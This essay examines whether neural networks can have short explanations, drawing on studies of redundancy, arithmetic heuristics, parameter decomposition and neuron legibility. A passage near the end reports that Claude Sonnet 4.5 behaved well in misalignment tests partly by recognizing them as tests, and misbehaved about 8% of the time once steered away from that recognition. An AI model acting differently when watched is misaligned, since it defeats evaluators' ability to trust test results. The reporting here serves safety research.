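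Larger models may have less recovery to explain. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38. A smaller net recovery doesn't necessarily make the rule shorter, because it can come from large responses that cancel out. Gupta and colleagues found that some backup responses protected the answer at every size they tested.

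## What the counts imply for claims of irreducible complexity

One argument against fully explaining neural networks depends on how one counts their parts. It has three steps:

1. A faithful account of even one behavior has to mention many components.
2. Therefore no short account of that behavior exists.
3. A large model has an enormous number of behaviors, so nobody will ever reverse-engineer one completely.

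Step 2 follows from step 1 only if the components differ from each other, because a long list of components can have a short description if most of them are copies.

### Who holds this view

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott come close to this argument in their AI Frontiers essay. They compare AI models to the weather and to living things, which scientists study through large-scale patterns because tracing every molecule would be hopeless. They doubt that anyone could distill terabytes of weights into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If that were possible, the model itself could perhaps be much simpler. They also warn that compression loses rare cases, where the risks often are.

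Their claims are more careful than the three steps above. They write that a graspable explanation "may be intractable", but they don't claim that none exists. Nor do they argue from the number of components. They also favor studying models at a higher level, through patterns of activity across many neurons.

Reducing a description from a terabyte to a kilobyte, about the length of a paragraph, means making it a billion times shorter. Merging copies could do that only if every mechanism occurred about a billion times. But a complete explanation could be as long as an encyclopedia and still be useful, provided that people could read the parts they needed. Whether it could be much shorter than the network is therefore a more interesting question than whether it could fit in a kilobyte.

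The size of the weights file is also a poor measure of how much there is to explain. Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights that doesn't require a list of parts. Suppose a network predicts each training answer before learning from it. Its early predictions are poor, so correcting them takes more bits than correcting the trained network's predictions would. The total excess, called the prequential regret, is the bound for a receiver who already has the inputs and knows the training method. If the excess averaged 0.1 bits over a trillion predictions, the bound would be 12.5 gigabytes, however large the weights file was. Someone could rebuild the network from that description, but it wouldn't explain how the network works.

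### A thousand components

Suppose a behavior involves 1,000 components, each mechanism takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the network has about a million places where a component could be. Specifying a component's place then takes about 20 bits. If every component uses a different mechanism, the full explanation takes about 1,020,000 bits. If the components share only ten mechanisms, specifying which one each component uses takes another 4 bits, but the total falls to about 34,000 bits because each mechanism is described only once. These figures are invented, but they show how much shorter an explanation can be when components are similar.

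| The 1,000 components are | Mechanisms | Places and labels | Corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of ten mechanisms | 10,000 | 24,000 | 0 | 34,000 |
| Near copies, each 10% different | 10,000 | 24,000 | 99,000 | 133,000 |
| Near copies, each 50% different | 10,000 | 24,000 | 495,000 | 529,000 |
| All different | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 1,020,000 |

Every row has 1,000 components, but the last description is 30 times as long as the first. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails for exact copies and holds for 1,000 unrelated heuristics. For near copies, it depends on the corrections, which make up three quarters of the total length even at 10%.

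### Necessary parts and short descriptions

Redundancy refutes the claim that a network needs every one of its parts, but not the claim that it has no shorter description. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep their overall behavior when researchers remove entire layers. This shows that the models can do without some layers, but not how long a description of those layers must be.

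In *Frivolous Units* (2021), Casper, Boix and colleagues draw a similar distinction for individual neurons, or units. A unit is prunable if removing it leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. It is redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer. They prove that a network can have more of one kind without more of the other.

A simplified version of their proof starts with a network whose output is the activity $u$ of a single unit. There are several ways to add a second unit without changing the output:

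| Second unit | Output | Can the network lose the second unit? | Is there a second mechanism to describe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with an output weight of 0 | $u + 0u$ | Yes | No |
| A copy with a large negative weight | $50u - 49u$ | No | No |
| An unrelated unit with a weight of 0 | $u + 0v$ | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, removing the copy makes the output 50 times too large. Both units are necessary, yet the description contains one mechanism and two weights. In the last row, the network doesn't need the second unit, but explaining what that unit computes requires a new description from scratch. Ablation alone can't distinguish these cases from ones where necessary units lengthen the description and unnecessary units don't.

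### Wider image classifiers

Casper and colleagues also trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. Extra width didn't reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, doubling the width multiplied their measure of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and their measure of redundant units by 1.8 to 2.2. Doubling the width doubles the number of units, so the prunable units grew much faster than the network, while the redundant units grew at about the same rate as the network.

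The researchers conclude that a thinner network could compute nearly the same function. This is good evidence that a network can be less complex than its size suggests. It also suggests that Hendrycks and Hiscott are partly right that a model with a short explanation could be made smaller. But copies in different layers are harder to remove than copies in the same layer. The network could store their shared weights once, but it would still have to run each copy.

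These results don't transfer easily to language models. A redundant unit in this sense may be a weighted sum of hundreds of other units rather than a copy of one, and an explanation of the actual network would have to state those weights. Casper and colleagues also kept the task fixed as they widened the networks. Developers of language models usually add training data along with width, so the extra neurons may store new information.

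### Heuristics for arithmetic

Arithmetic in language models seems to support claims of irreducible complexity. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how several models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the upper half of the MLP layers in Llama3-8B produces the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough, or about 3,200 in total.

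Nikankin and colleagues found that each neuron seemed to follow its own simple rule, and they did not find a single algorithm such as column addition. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Many such rules each raise the logit of the right answer a little, which Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics".

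Yet the rules have a lot in common. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into a few families. Some respond when a number lies in a certain range, some when it leaves a certain remainder after division, some when its digits match a pattern, and others when the two inputs are equal. For division problems, another family promotes a small set of unrelated answers.

A description can state each family once and then give the settings for each neuron. For addition, 16 bits are enough for one rule: 3 for the family, 2 for the number it applies to, and at most 11 for the range, remainder or digit pattern. Specifying the neuron's place takes 18 bits. With one rule for each of the 2,912 classified neurons, the list is

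$$2{,}912 \times (16 + 18) = 99{,}008 \text{ bits,}$$

or about 12 kilobytes. The weights of these neurons take 286 million bits at 8 bits per weight, nearly 2,900 times as many. So even 2,912 different heuristics can have a fairly short description if they come from a few templates.

That figure is too optimistic because the labels are only approximate. Nikankin and colleagues assign a rule to a neuron if the rule predicts at least 60% of the problems that activate the neuron most. Take a rule that covers 10,000 of the 90,601 addition problems with inputs from 0 to 300. A neuron that barely qualifies misses 4,000 of them and responds to 4,000 others. Listing those exceptions takes about 33,000 bits, a third as many as the neuron's weights take. If every neuron were like this, the description would still be about a third as long as the weights.

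Many exceptions probably follow a simple pattern. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200" because the researchers tried only certain ranges. Correcting the label takes a few bits. The length of the shortest explanation therefore depends on what the exceptions look like, which the 91% figure doesn't show.

Nikankin and colleagues also disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems that the heuristic covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. One reason it didn't fall further is degeneracy, meaning that several unrelated heuristics support the same answer. The model can partly do without any one heuristic, but the explanation still has to include all of them.

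### One algorithm or many rules

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that three mid-sized models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. As the number grows, the point moves along a line and also around four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to complete. The models add two numbers by combining their rotations, much as moving a clock's hand forward three hours and then four moves it seven hours in total.

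In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one formula to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons. For each neuron, the formula uses 27 adjustable numbers in place of the 4,096 input weights from the residual stream. When they put the formula's values into the model and replaced all other neurons with their averages, the model reached about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. This suggests that thousands of neurons are variations on one pattern, though the formula fails to recover about a quarter of the performance, which is a large share.

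The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a remainder rule, but its response is also a wave that repeats every two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate how the model combines the rotations, and that the rotation algorithm might be only one of several at work. The tests of GPT-J also differed. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100, on which the model was right 80.5% of the time. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 with no instructions in the prompt, and the model got 23% of the additions right.

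Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds digits. They ran Llama3-8B on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the units group's activations with those from a problem whose answer was 773. The model answered 573. Swapping the units group's activations in this way produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of addition problems, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group.

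The three groups may not be copies of one mechanism for adding digits. They contain largely different neurons, and the swaps don't show that they work in the same way. Component counts also vary widely between studies. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups, compared with about 1.5% in the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in the same model. An argument based on the number of components would therefore get very different results from these two studies.

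Reuse across tasks matters too, because step 3 of the pessimist's argument multiplies the length of one explanation by the number of behaviors. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3 models the same problems written as equations, word problems and Python code. The models used a core set of neurons for all three formats, mostly with the same families of heuristics. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

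The result concerns only the later MLP layers, where the model is already computing the answer. Reading a word problem may still require quite different machinery from reading an equation. The overlap was also greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell in larger sets that included less important ones. An explanation could describe the shared core once, but it would need additions for each format.

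### A whole model in pieces

Parameter decomposition gives totals for an entire language model, although a small one. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices of their four-layer model into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which 9,972 were in use. An average token position needed 205 of the pieces in use, or 2.1%.

The explanation of a single prediction is short, but the complete dictionary is about as long as the network. A rank-one piece has 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the 205 pieces for one position contain between 1.1% and 2.8% as many numbers as the 28 million weights that VPD split up. All 9,972 pieces together contain between 54% and 135% as many. Merging similar pieces might shorten the dictionary, but nobody has measured by how much.

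The short explanation also loses some of the model's ability. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces. "Compute recovered" is the share of the original training after which the model predicted text equally well.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
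| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The compute figures look worse than the losses because late in training a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute. Using only the pieces with an importance above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, so compressing text with this reduced model would take about a third of a bit more per token. That error is modest for many purposes, but it is large for someone who wants to explain what the final 88% of training added to the model.

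Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an earlier attempt to replace one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, which recovered about 10% of the compute. Their method does well by that standard, but the comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size and training.

### Legible neurons

Even if an explanation has to be long, its parts might be easy to read. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

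Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one considers. The essay still seriously challenges the idea that networks are too tangled to understand. It suggests that many neurons that appear to have several jobs started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

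However, a legible explanation can still be long. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles. Labels of 100 characters each would take up about 330 megabytes. That is roughly 1% of the size of the model's weights at 8 bits each, but reading the labels full-time would take almost two years. They would also leave out how the neurons connect, and tens of thousands of poles would still have no explanation.

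Cammarata's image models also suggest that extra neurons need not be copies. Across networks whose sizes varied 300-fold, a small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one might have separate neurons for particular kinds. These separate neurons are probably no more than near copies. A description could cover what cars have in common once, but it would still have to include what is distinctive about each kind.

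### The pessimist's best reply

A pessimist can accept everything above about exact copies and reply that real networks contain few of them. The correction for each near copy may be small, but a large network has many components, so the corrections add up.

The earlier example shows how much this limits compression. A component that differs from its template by 10% adds 100 bits of corrections and 24 bits for its place and label. A separate description would take 1,020 bits. However many near copies there are, merging them can't shorten the explanation by more than

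$$\frac{1{,}020}{124} \approx 8.2 \text{ times.}$$

A terabyte would still leave more than 100 gigabytes. With 1% corrections, each copy would add 34 bits, so the limit would be a factor of 30. This calculation assumes the corrections have no pattern. If near copies differ only in a few settings, as curve detectors do in their angle, what remains can be tiny.

One could also leave out the residue, within the error tolerance that Gauderis and colleagues allow. But if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the omitted corrections could include the rare cases that matter for safety, so an explanation with an average error of 1% could still miss the one situation in which a model does something dangerous. Allowing errors is therefore reasonable for understanding how a model usually adds numbers, but much harder to defend for ruling out a rare failure.

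Merging copies also doesn't shorten the explanation of mechanisms that are distinct. A model that has learned a million unrelated facts needs a million entries in its explanation, even if it looks them all up in the same way. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a complete account of a large model to be long. Such an account can still be understood, since a dictionary is long for the same reason and people use dictionaries easily.

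### What each count concludes

If we count a copied mechanism once, we can infer almost nothing from the number of components about whether a short explanation exists. That depends on how many distinct mechanisms there are and how large the residues are. The arithmetic results suggest that templates can shorten an explanation a great deal, but that describing the exceptions could add back most of the length. No one has measured the number of distinct mechanisms or the size of the residues for a whole language model.

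If the length of an explanation is the number of components it counts, step 2 of the argument is true by definition, because an account with many parts is long. But length in this sense does not support the claim that nobody could summarize the network briefly.

Counting only the pieces each input uses gives the most optimistic answer, but that answer applies just to individual predictions. Understanding everything the model could do would require nearly all of the 9,972 pieces.

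A low learning coefficient would be evidence against the claim that a network is as complex as its number of weights suggests, but current estimates of the coefficient for language models are too unreliable to test that claim.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

People can give up on complete explanations without believing that none exist. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda (2025) gives several reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, its own and others'. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviors that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. More capable models had also made it possible to study safety problems directly.

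The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was part of this. Researchers spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but found it hard to tell how much a better score mattered. On practical tasks, the method was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but less useful when they already knew what they wanted to find.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how a much simpler method revealed a model's misbehavior without a complete explanation of the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in tests of misalignment, partly because it recognized them as tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. According to the team's full post, the model then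 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

These reasons mostly concern effort and usefulness. The full post calls near-complete reverse engineering "far out of reach" but says that the team can't rule out success with more time and investment. In an interview about the race to read AI minds, Nanda came closer to the pessimist's view, saying that "complexities and messiness" made it hard to understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. Hendrycks replied to the post that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The team's disappointment is some evidence that networks are hard to explain, but we would also expect it if short explanations existed and current methods were bad at finding them.

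*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the larger goal but acknowledges that full understanding might not be possible. The hope is that small models will reveal recurring motifs that make larger ones easier to explain. Researchers could test this by explaining one network and then measuring how many extra bits they need to explain a second. If the second explanation took almost as many bits as the first, the two networks would share little structure to build on.
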